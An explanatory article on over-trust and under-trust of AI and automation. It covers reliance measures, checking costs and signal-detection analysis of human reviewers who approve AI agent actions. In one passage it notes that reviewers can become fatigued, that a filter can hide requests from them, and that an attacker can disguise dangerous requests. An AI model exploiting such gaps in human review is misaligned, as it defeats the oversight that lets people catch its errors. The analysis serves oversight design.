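# Over-trust and under-trust in AI: how the design of human-machine teams changes risk

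## What over-trust and under-trust in machines mean

A person over-trusts a machine when they have more confidence in it than its reliability on the task warrants, and under-trusts it when they have less. Researchers first studied both in aircraft, ships and factory control rooms. The same questions now arise for AI systems that read medical images, write software or act on a user's behalf. The object of study is the human-machine team, which is one or more people and an automated system that share a task and divide up the work of proposing, deciding, acting and checking. People use the system through its interface, which includes what appears on the screen, how the output is worded, when the system asks for a decision, and what they can stop or change.

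Conventional software for electrocardiograms (ECGs), the tracings of the heart's electrical activity, adds an interpretation to each tracing. Some authors hold that a doctor need not immediately review a tracing marked "normal". *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as "Normal" by Conventional Algorithms* describes 42 patients who had a proven heart attack from a blocked coronary artery and at least one tracing that such software had called normal. A doctor who trusted the software in a case like these would delay treatment of a heart attack.

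Under-trust means rejecting a machine's output when it is right. *Human vs Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Coronary Occlusions in ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction* describes a tracing from which an AI application correctly identified a blocked artery and recommended an immediate X-ray examination of the heart's vessels. None of the cardiologists who read the same tracing thought it urgent. The study compared the cardiologists with the software, so none of them overruled it. But a cardiologist who saw the AI's reading and still treated the case as not urgent would have rejected a correct warning.

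Following the false "normal" is a wrong acceptance, and dismissing the true warning is a wrong rejection. An observer can count these errors but cannot tell from the count what either doctor thought of the software.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a research review, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed by it. Reliance is behaviour, such as following a system's output or leaving it to act. The review links trust to reliance through a series of steps drawn from social psychology. Information and experience produce beliefs about the system, and the person's evaluation of those beliefs forms the attitude. The attitude inclines the person towards an intention, which they carry out only as far as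 time and circumstances allow.

So people's reliance on a machine doesn't always match their trust in it. A doctor may trust the ECG software but not use it because opening the program takes longer than reading the tracing herself. A colleague may distrust it but follow it anyway at four in the morning with a full waiting room. Lee and See argue against rival definitions of trust because those definitions obscure this difference. The most widely used definition they found, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention. Some authors treat trust as the risky act itself. Under these definitions, an increase in reliance caused by workload or low self-confidence looks like an increase in trust. A designer who mistakes it for one will try to correct users' opinion of the machine when the problem is that they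 have no time to check it.

Lee and See use the word calibration for the match between trust and capability. Over-trust is trust above what the system can do, and under-trust (their word is "distrust") is trust below it. They also define resolution and specificity. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability. If an update halves the software's errors and the doctor's opinion hardly changes, resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions. Suppose the software reads heart rhythm very well and blocked arteries badly. A doctor with one middling opinion of the whole product under-trusts it on rhythm and over-trusts it on arteries, even with the same patient. A questionnaire with only a question about her trust in "the system" would not show this.

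Reliance also needs a standard, and the outcome of a single case is a bad one. People over-rely on a system when they follow it more often than the information available to them justifies, and under-rely when they follow it less often than that. If the software is right 99 times in 100 and a doctor cannot tell which reading is wrong, it is sensible for her to follow it every time, even though she will accept one wrong reading. Many papers nonetheless call such wrong acceptances "over-reliance", a confusion that formal measures of reliance are meant to remove.

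### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Much of the later vocabulary goes back to *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997), which distinguished four things people do with automation. One of these is use, the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off, as when a pilot engages the autopilot for the cruise and disengages it to land. Trust, mental workload and risk all influence that decision, and Parasuraman and Riley thought it was hard to predict because individuals differ so much.

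Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its crew did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Lee and See cite paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefits.

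According to Parasuraman and Riley, disuse commonly comes from false alarms, partly because when a fault is rare, even an alarm that is accurate by most ordinary measures can be wrong most of the times it sounds. If a fault is present in 10 of every 10,000 checks, an alarm that catches all 10 but also sounds in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong will produce about 100 false alarms and 10 true ones. An operator who responds to it finds nothing wrong about ten times out of eleven, and soon stops hurrying. Designers cause this when they set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is.

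Unlike misuse and disuse, abuse is committed by designers and managers rather than the operator. Designers abuse automation when they automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, and managers do so when they install the result with the same disregard. A hospital might buy software to read chest X-rays, keep its radiologists on to confirm the readings, and halve their time for each image without asking whether a person can check one that quickly. The radiologist's job becomes whatever the software leaves over, or, in Parasuraman and Riley's terms, a by-product of the automation. They observed that most writing on automation dealt with technical matters, and that its economic benefits also drew public attention to what the machines could do, which helps to explain how such jobs come about. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, since a radiologist with too little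 time may approve every reading, or may give up on a tool that keeps interrupting her.

Whether an act counts as misuse or disuse depends on the possible gains and losses. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) assume that a rational decision maker relies on an aid when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses. Disuse is failing to rely on the aid in those cases, and misuse is relying on it when ignoring it would be better. By this test, a doctor may be right to act on an alarm that is usually false if missing a heart attack is far worse than doing a needless examination.

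### Automation bias, complacency and algorithm aversion

The terms "misuse" and "disuse" describe what a person does without specifying the cause. Three other terms name more specific tendencies, and writers often treat them as the same.

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Mosier and Skitka, who coined the term in 1996, wrote of a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted by Dzindolet and colleagues). Wiener defined complacency in 1981 as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion"; in behaviour, it means watching an automated process less closely than its failures require. Algorithm aversion, a form of under-trust, is a preference for human judgment over a machine's even when the machine is more accurate.

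Suppose a doctor is working a night shift on a ward where software interprets each new ECG and continuously watches the patients' heart monitors. She opens a tracing, sees "normal" at the top and does not examine the waveform as she would have if the printout had no interpretation. This is automation bias. Later, because the software has raised no alarm for hours, she stops checking the live screens and misses a change that the software also misses. This is complacency, which can happen without the software producing any output. Near morning, the software flags a blocked artery. She has seen figures showing that it outperforms doctors on such tracings, but she still prefers her own reading because it is a doctor's. This is algorithm aversion. If she had overruled the software because the patient's history suggested a different diagnosis, it would not be algorithm aversion, even if she turned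 out to be wrong, because she would have been using evidence that the software lacked.

A person's search can suffer even when the machine is right. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, an article on AI in breast imaging, describes a hypothetical radiologist who reads a mammogram after an ultrasound has reported a suspicious lesion. She finds the lesion, the AI tool gives it a high risk score, and she stops looking. She misses a small cluster of suspicious calcium deposits in the other breast. The article calls this "satisfaction of report", which means accepting an earlier report without independently reassessing it. Because the AI was right about the lesion it flagged, a count of how often people accept wrong AI output would not include this error.

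### Four ways to divide the work

How over-trust and under-trust do harm depends on the person's job in the team. In the ECG cases, the machine produces an advisory reading and the person decides. She has the tracing in front of her and could judge it unaided, so she can weigh the machine's reading against her own. She can err by accepting a wrong reading or by rejecting a correct one.

In other teams, the system runs by itself and the person monitors it, stepping in when something goes wrong. The crew of the Royal Majesty had this job. Complacency matters most in these teams because nothing prompts the person to make a decision, and they accept an error by doing nothing.

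In a third arrangement, the person approves each action before the system takes it. AI agents, which are programs that use tools such as a web browser or a file system to carry out multi-step tasks, can work this way. The agent proposes a command, and the user allows or refuses it. This gives the user tight control in principle, but the requests may be numerous and mostly harmless, and each may show a single command without the plan it belongs to. The decline in scrutiny as a person answers many such requests is called approval fatigue.

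The person can also delegate a whole task and review the result. This saves the most attention, but the reviewer may not see the steps behind the result. A report can read well even if it relies on a file that the agent misread early on. Some steps, such as sending an email, cannot be undone by the time the review begins. Rejecting the result can also mean doing the whole task again.

Real teams mix these arrangements, and Lee and See caution that reliance is often a matter of degree. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, add that a designer can automate each stage of a task (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out) to a different degree. ECG software, for example, automates most of the analysis but none of the treatment, which a single scale from "manual" to "automatic" cannot describe.

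### Why this counts as an AI risk

A human check is one of the most common safeguards that organisations put around an AI system, and some laws require one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) holds that generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, may call for additional human review and closer management oversight, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024). The safeguard works only if the person can detect the machine's errors and does detect them. Either condition can fail while the check formally remains in place.

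A 2013 overdose at an American hospital shows over-trust in ordinary software, with no AI involved. Staff at a University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) hospital gave a boy 39 antibiotic pills when the correct dose was one, according to an interview the university published (UCSF, 2015). GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that the dose seemed large to the nurse, and she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead, she scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the system confirmed 39. She had given this drug only as a liquid or intravenously, according to EyeWorld, an eye surgeons' magazine, so she had little experience to judge the number by. The boy had a seizure and stopped breathing, but lived. The nurse was right to doubt the dose, but she checked it with a system that could only repeat the mistaken prescription.

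Generative AI can reproduce that trap on a larger scale. The generative AI edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) warns of "confabulation", confidently stated false content, and gives the example of a false summary of a patient's records that leads doctors to a wrong diagnosis. The system may also invent reasoning or citations to support its answer. A reader who checks the answer against them is then in the nurse's position, comparing one product of the system with another. A check is more useful when the person has a separate source. *Navigating the Spectrum*, a study of chest X-rays, notes that most AI tools use only the frontal view, while the radiologist also has the side view. If she does not use it, a false AI finding of a collapsed lung could at worst lead to a needless chest tube.

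Adding a human reviewer can increase the number of errors. In an invented example, a system gets 5 of 100 cases wrong. The reviewer corrects 3 of the 5 errors but also replaces 4 of the 95 correct outputs with wrong answers, so the team makes 6 errors where the machine alone made 5. A slightly better reviewer would leave the team with fewer errors than the machine alone. Because the effect can go either way, it makes sense to measure a human check before counting it as protection.

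NIST's generative AI profile of July 2024 (AI 600-1) lists "Human-AI Configuration" as one of its 12 risks. It defines the risk as "arrangements of or interactions between a human and an AI system" that can result in the person inappropriately treating the system as human, or experiencing algorithmic aversion, automation bias, over-reliance or emotional entanglement. NIST says that experts who know little about how such systems work may avoid them needlessly and lose the benefit, while people may come to over-rely on the systems as they become more reliable. It adds that automation bias can make other risks worse, such as confabulation, because a false statement does more damage when the reader defers to it.

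The word "arrangements" is useful in the definition because it covers the interface and the division of work as well as the person and the model. A footnote in the same document is less helpful because it suggests a possible grouping of the 12 risks that puts this one under "misuse by humans (or malicious use)", next to abusive content and information security. Misuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense doesn't require malice, as the example of the nurse with the barcode scanner shows.

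## Formal models of when to follow a machine

Judging whether someone follows a machine too often requires knowing how often they should follow it. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) show how to calculate this using statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. They compare what people did with what an ideally rational person could have achieved with the same information, and split the shortfall into two parts.

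Three doctors, Anna, Ben and Carl, each read the same 100 X-rays for a fracture, and so does a piece of software. The doctors are all right in the same 70 cases, and the software is right in 85. Doctor and software are both right in 60 cases, only the software in 25, only the doctor in 10, and neither in 5. Because the answer is yes or no, they also agree when both are wrong, so they agree in 65 cases and disagree in 35.

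Each doctor notes a first reading, sees the software's reading and then decides. When the two agree, the doctor keeps the shared answer, so only the 35 disagreements require a choice. In 20 of them the image is sharp, and the software is right 19 times. In the other 15 the image is blurry, and the software is right 6 times, while the doctor, who has also examined the patient, is right 9 times. Anna follows the software on sharp images and keeps her own reading on blurry ones. Ben always follows the software. Carl, like Anna, follows it in 20 of the disagreements, but he picks them at random.

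### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the probability that they choose the machine's answer when it differs from their own. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures the same thing under the name "switch fraction". Cases where the person and the machine agree don't count, because they don't show whose judgment the person followed. Anna and Carl each have a reliance level of 20 in 35, or 57%, and Ben's is 100%.

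The rational baseline is the best score available to someone who must choose one source in advance and follow it in every case. Here that source is the software, which scores 85. The rational benchmark is the best expected score for someone who sees each case and both answers, knows how likely each source is to be right in such a case, and follows the one more likely to be right. That person would do what Anna does and score 60 + 19 + 9 = 88. The gap of 3 cases is the most that combining the doctor and the software can add to the score of the better one alone. Guo and colleagues use this gap as their unit of measurement.

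The benchmark also sets the ideal reliance level, which is how often the rational person follows the machine when the two disagree. A person over-relies if their level is higher and under-relies if it is lower. The ideal here is 57%, so Ben over-relies and the other two are at the ideal level.

Yet Carl does worst, with a total of about 78.6. The software is right in about 14.3 of the 20 disagreements where he follows it, and he is right in about 4.3 of the 15 where he doesn't.

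To separate Carl's problem from Ben's, Guo and colleagues add a third reference score, the best that a rational person could do if forced to follow the machine exactly as often as the real person did. For Carl this is 88, because Anna gets 88 at the same rate. For Ben it is 85, because someone who follows the software in every disagreement has nothing left to choose. The two losses are then:

- Reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the person's own rate) ÷ the gap of 3 cases
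- Discrimination loss = (best score at the person's own rate − actual score) ÷ the gap of 3 cases

Anna has neither loss. Ben has a reliance loss of 1 and no discrimination loss, which means he loses all of the gain that the combination could have added by following the machine too often. Carl has no reliance loss and a discrimination loss of about 3.1, which means he loses more than three times that gain by following the machine in the wrong cases.

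Both losses are measured in points scored, not in how often the human follows the AI. Guo and colleagues justify this with an extreme case in which neither the human nor the AI has any information about the answer. Any rate of following would then produce the same poor score, so a researcher who compared only rates could report severe over-reliance that had no effect on the score.

The ideal rate also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The scores above treat all errors as equally bad. Suppose that dismissing a correct reading from the software does twice as much harm as accepting a wrong one. On the 15 blurry disagreements, keeping one's own reading leads to 6 errors, which count double for a total of 12, while following the software leads to 9 errors, for a total of 9. Following the software every time is now best, so Ben is relying on it ideally and Anna is under-relying,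 although neither has changed what they do.

### Why a wrong acceptance need not be over-reliance

Many researchers count every case where a person accepts wrong advice as over-reliance and every case where a person rejects correct advice as under-reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance and found that 10 used this definition, which they call the traditional view.

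By that definition Anna over-relies six times. She accepts one wrong reading of a sharp image, and in five more cases she and the software make the same mistake. She also under-relies six times, on the blurry images that the software read correctly. Yet nobody with her information could expect to do better. In the five shared mistakes the software doesn't influence her, because she gives her wrong answer before she sees the software's.

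Guo and colleagues object that the traditional definition leads to contradictions. When a team does better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone, the natural conclusion is that the person follows the machine too little. But several studies that found such teams also found that most of the loss came from accepting wrong recommendations, which the traditional definition counts as following the machine too much. Carl's score of 78.6 falls between 70 and 85, and he accepts about 11 wrong readings, so both diagnoses fit him. Both are wrong, because he follows the machine at the ideal rate but chooses very badly when to follow it. The traditional definition also ignores how serious a mistake is. Accepting a wrong answer is a minor mistake when the machine and the person were about equally likely to be right, and a serious one when the person was much more likely to be right.

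Other tests that compare acceptance rates have similar trouble. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a standard acceptance rate, and lists three signs of excessive reliance that they use instead. Carl shows none of them. The first is accepting outputs more often than the system is accurate, but Carl ends up with the software's answer in 85 cases of 100, which matches its accuracy. The second is accepting wrong outputs more often than correct ones, but he accepts about 71% of the wrong ones and 87% of the correct ones, mainly because he and the software so often agree when both are right. The third is following the system more often when it would make a correct first answer wrong than when it would make a wrong one correct, but he follows it 57% of the time in both situations.

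Following an AI too often and following it on the wrong questions call for different fixes. Guo and colleagues reanalysed data from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had found no clear improvement from explanations and suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling users the AI's average accuracy might correct how often they followed it, but they needed a way to recognise the questions it was likely to get wrong.

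Another reanalysis covered a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfectly rational participant would have gained almost nothing by adding their own judgment, so the benchmark was barely above the baseline. This made the experiment poorly suited to finding teams that beat the machine. Both experiments are older than today's AI assistants, so the reanalyses are more useful as a demonstration of method than as evidence of how people rely on current systems.

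The method's weak point is its benchmark. If X-rays are either sharp or blurry, researchers can count how often the software is right on each kind, but they can't do this when every case is a different piece of text. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate the benchmark in two ways. One estimate is too high because it assumes a rational person would have known the pattern in the data in advance. The other groups similar cases together and tends to be too low. They report the higher figures and say the lower ones led to the same conclusions.

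The generous estimate can be much too high. If every X-ray in the example were a unique case, the imagined rational doctor would settle all 35 disagreements correctly and score 95. Anna would then have a reliance loss of 0.5 and a discrimination loss of 0.2, even though she used all the information she could see. The gap between people's scores and such a benchmark is therefore an upper limit on what a better interface could recover, and perhaps much more than any interface will recover.

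The framework also does not separate two possible causes of discrimination loss. A person can misjudge how likely the AI is to be right, or how likely they are to be right themselves. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and leave separating them to future work.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose a pair of measures that need no benchmark. As in the X-ray example, the person answers, sees the AI's advice and answers again. The researchers set aside the cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, and calculate one ratio for each way of disagreeing:

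- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person starts wrong and the AI is right, the share in which the person switches to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person starts right and the AI is wrong, the share in which the person keeps their own answer.

A perfect score is 1 on both ratios. For the three doctors, the first ratio covers the 25 cases in which only the software was right, and the second covers the 10 in which only the doctor was right. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 studies used this approach, as many as used the traditional one.

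| | Correct out of 100 | Reliance level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (uses the cue) | 88 | 57% | 0 | 0 | 76% | 90% |
| Ben (always follows) | 85 | 100% | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Carl (follows at random) | 78.6 | 57% | 0 | 3.1 | 57% | 43% |

Neither ratio means much without the other, because Ben has a perfect score on the first and a doctor who ignored the software would have one on the second. Together, they show whether a person can tell good advice from bad. Carl keeps his own correct answer 43% of the time, so he switches to a wrong one 57% of the time, which is also how often he switches to a right one. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) combines the two into a single number by dividing the rate of switching to correct advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice. A result of 1 means that a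 person follows the advice equally often whether it is right or wrong. Anna's result is 7.6. Ben and Carl both get 1, Ben because he always switches and Carl because he switches 57% of the time in both cases.

The same check changes how one reads Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, which asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice from a support vector machine, an older kind of text classifier. Among participants who saw the advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was about 30% and relative self-reliance about 72%. In other words, they switched to correct advice about 30% of the time and to wrong advice about 28% of the time. That looks much more like a general reluctance to switch than an ability to recognise errors, although the researchers took the 72% to mean that people could recognise wrong advice and rely on themselves. A rise in an overall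 score can mislead for similar reasons. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a measure of appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points without helping people tell right advice from wrong.

The ratios also don't reflect how often each situation comes up. Ben's score of zero covers only 10 cases, while his perfect score covers 25. In the hotel experiment, the classifier was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers selected reviews so that it was right on only half of the ones each participant saw. Someone who always followed it would do far worse on such a sample than in ordinary use.

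Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the team does better than both the person alone and the AI alone, which is complementary performance. They don't name any pair of values as the right one. Of the three doctors, only Anna meets this standard. It is a reasonable goal where the machine's errors follow a pattern that someone could learn. Where the errors are random, as Schemmer and colleagues point out, the best policy is to always follow whichever source is better on average, and a person who does so can equal that source but never beat it. Without the difference between sharp and blurry images, Ben would be the rational doctor, but his reliance still wouldn't be appropriate by this definition. Guo and colleagues' two losses would then be undefined, because the gap they are divided by would be zero.

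All of these measures require people to give a first answer, and asking for one can change what they do next. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Reliance was closer to the ideal among those who had to make their own prediction before seeing the AI's. A test that asks for a first answer may therefore overstate how appropriately people will rely on a product that shows its output straight away.

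The measures also need answers that are clearly right or wrong. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), studies of reliance on AI have typically used models that predict one of a fixed set of labels. A user who asks a language model for a ten-page report may have no first answer to compare it with. She may keep most of the report, rewrite some pages and miss a false sentence in what she keeps. Researchers could divide the report into claims and score each one, but the result would depend on how they divided it.

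### The cost of checking

The example has so far ignored the time doctors need to look at a case again, which may give them good reason not to. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, describe a theory from Vasconcelos and colleagues that people weigh the effort of verifying an AI's answer against the risk of accepting a wrong one. Raees and Papangelis contrast writing an email to one's boss, where an unprofessional message would be damaging, with judging the sentiment of a tweet, where a wrong answer would matter little.

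Suppose an office worker uses an AI system to fill in customer records. Checking a record takes her 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and each error that gets through takes up 60 minutes of her time later. If a share *p* of the records contain an error, a check saves her *p* × 0.8 × 60 = 48*p* minutes on average. Checking therefore saves her time overall only if *p* is above 2 ÷ 48, or about 4.2%.

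But an error in a customer's record also takes up the time of the customer and the colleagues who deal with the complaint. If it takes up 600 minutes in total, including her 60, the threshold falls to 2 ÷ 480, or about 0.42%. At any error rate between the two thresholds, skipping the check is rational for her but harmful overall. If 2% of records contain errors, checking 100 records would take her 200 minutes and save her 96, so by skipping the checks she gains 104 minutes while the other people involved lose 864.

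This worker may know the error rate exactly and have no illusions about the system, so it would be wrong to call her complacent or biased. Training her to trust it less would make her judgment worse without giving her a reason to check. An employer could give her a reason by counting checking as part of her job, or by making her answer for more of the damage. In experiments on explanations, people engaged with them more when the reward for a correct answer was higher. A designer could make the check quicker by showing each entry next to the document it came from. If that cut the check to 30 seconds, her own threshold would drop to about 1%, and at a 2% error rate she would check for her own benefit. The threshold also depends on how many errors the check catches. A hurried look that still takes 2 minutes but catches only 20% of errors benefits her only when more than about 17% of the records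 are wrong.

The calculation assumes that she knows the error rate, which is doubtful for a new tool. If 5% of records contain an error, it is in her interest to check. But more than a third of users in her position would find no errors in their first 20 records, and might reasonably stop checking. Those who stopped would then learn of errors only when someone else pointed them out.

It also assumes that every record is equally likely to be wrong. Suppose that a tenth of the records come from handwritten forms and have an error rate of 15%, while the rest have a rate of about 0.6%. The average is still about 2%, but now she gains by checking only the handwritten records. She can use the handwriting to decide where to direct her attention, as Anna can with blurry images. The other records still have an error rate above 0.42%, so checking them too would be better for everyone taken together.

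### Signal detection and rare failures

The calculation changes again when the errors are very rare and very harmful, as they may be for someone who approves the actions of an AI agent. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, describes such a reviewer by her discrimination, which is how well she can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, and her response bias, which is how readily she says "stop" when unsure. She can catch more dangerous requests just by becoming more suspicious, but she will also stop more harmless ones.

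The theory also applies to advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) fitted a signal detection model to 10 datasets, including diagnoses of skin lesions and judgments of fake videos. When AI advice contradicted people's first answer, they adopted it 34% of the time if it was correct and 20% of the time if it was wrong. They had a slight ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice, but they were generally reluctant to change their answers. Berger and colleagues conclude that both weaknesses limit how well such teams perform. Almost all the data come from studies published between 2019 and 2024, so the AI systems were older ones.

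Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of an agent's requests is dangerous, and that the reviewer catches 80% of dangerous requests and wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones. In 1,000 requests, she will stop on average 0.8 dangerous ones and about 50 harmless ones, so only about 1.6% of the requests she stops are dangerous. Parasuraman and Riley described the same problem with alarms for rare faults.

People are bad at this kind of reasoning. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) describes base rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. In its example of breast cancer screening, the test detects 80% of cancers, but only about 7% of women who test positive once have the disease, and physicians often mistake the first figure for the second. A manager with the same habit might hear that a reviewer catches 80% of dangerous requests and assume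 that most of the requests the reviewer stops are dangerous.

Overall accuracy does not help in judging the careful reviewer. She is right only 95% of the time, while someone who approved every request without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time. Leaving aside the time she spends reading, her work is worthwhile if missing a dangerous request does more harm than about 62 needless stops. It is well worth having if a needless stop wastes a minute and a dangerous request would delete a company's customer database. But the person who is interrupted may not be the one who would lose the data, so this case has the same conflict of interest as the customer records example.

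The reviewer could reduce needless stops by becoming less suspicious. Suppose she wrongly stops only 0.5% of harmless requests, and her ability to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones stays the same. Under the bell-shaped distributions that signal detection theory usually assumes, she would make about 12 stops for each real catch, but she would catch only 46% of the dangerous requests instead of 80%. If the interface improved her ability to tell them apart, for example by showing what a command will delete before it runs, she might still catch 80% while wrongly stopping only 0.5% of harmless requests, which would mean about 7 stops per catch.

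Another way is to change which requests reach her. If a filter approved routine requests automatically, so that 1 in 20 of the rest was dangerous, she could work exactly as before and make only about 2 stops for each dangerous request she caught. But she would never see a dangerous request that the filter approved.

All these figures hold only if the reviewer's catch rate is constant. An attacker who knows what she looks for can make a dangerous request resemble a harmless one, and her catch rate may then be far below 80%. The rate is also hard to measure in ordinary work because dangerous requests are so rare, which is one reason to test with planted errors. She may also become less alert over time. At 50 requests a day, she would see a dangerous one about once every 20 working days and would stop about 50 harmless ones in between.

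## Laboratory experiments on watching a machine that rarely fails

Long before AI agents existed, automation had given many pilots and plant operators the main job of watching for a machine to fail. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers were giving people work they could not do well. She reported no experiment, but later researchers tested parts of her argument.

### Bainbridge's argument

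Bainbridge describes designers who consider human operators unreliable and want to remove them. But designers also make mistakes, which can be a major source of trouble in a running plant. And because designers automate only what they know how to automate, operators are left with the remaining tasks, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when something goes wrong.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing around the target. After a long spell of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may perform like a novice. The process is also already behaving oddly when she has to take over, so she needs more skill than usual. Her knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people recall best what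 they use often. The operators of the first automated plants had learned the process by running it by hand, but Bainbridge warned that their successors would not have that experience.

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is doing now. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who must act quickly after an alarm has no time to do that.

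Citing vigilance research, Bainbridge claims that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators log the readings doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

When a company installs a computer because it decides faster or better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its decisions, it gives her what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". She cannot follow the decisions in real time. If the company automated them because human judgment was inadequate, she also has no good basis for telling which ones to accept.

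She concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. She suggests giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. She also wants automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. By contrast, she describes one plant where operators would switch the process to manual at night unless managers were present.

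### The complacency experiments

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people took part in two experiments on a desktop flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a report for the US Navy by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), gives more detail on what appears to be the first experiment, which had 24 participants.

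Each participant used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks to hold the main tanks at a set level. Meanwhile, software monitored four gauges and corrected any fault it detected. Sixteen faults occurred in every 10-minute block. The software caught 14 of them for some participants and 9 for others, and for a third group it alternated between the two levels from block to block. The researchers told everyone to focus on the joystick and the fuel, but warned that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

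People whose software alternated between good and poor performance soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those whose software's performance stayed constant caught far fewer, and whether it was good or poor made no significant difference. The researchers had predicted this from the psychologist Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of something they keep meeting in the same form and then stop examining it. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did not catch up with the other group.

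When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the software was. Competing work therefore seems to have caused much of the trouble, rather than an inability to keep watching. Bainbridge's half-hour limit could still hold, because she was writing about displays on which very little happens, and these gauges developed a fault about every 40 seconds.

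It is less clear that the constant group did anything wrong. They were told to focus on two other tasks, and without a set penalty for each missed fault, nobody can calculate how often a rational person would have checked the gauges. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object more broadly that calling it "over-reliance" when people miss what an alerting system fails to flag obscures several different mechanisms, and that the usual remedies, such as training, address only some of them.

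### Omission and commission errors

A person makes an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. They make a commission error when they follow a machine's wrong instruction without checking other evidence, or despite evidence that contradicts it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid, and reported that those without it did better. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as a warning about modern cockpit design.

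The detailed figures are more favourable to the aid. Skitka describes what is evidently the same experiment in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students tracked a target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button as they passed points on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction on another 6. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes and that the other instruments were always right.

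| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The figure of about 6 follows from subtracting the other rows from the total.)

The aid led to serious errors. When its instruction was wrong, students followed it almost two thirds of the time, although a look at the instruments would have shown the mistake. Yet students with the aid scored 5 points higher overall, because those without it missed many ordinary events. The aid increased correct responses by about 0.13 per event when it was right and reduced them by about 0.52 per event when it failed. If those rates stayed the same, it would stop helping once it failed on about one event in five. The rates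 might change, though, since people may watch a worse aid more closely.

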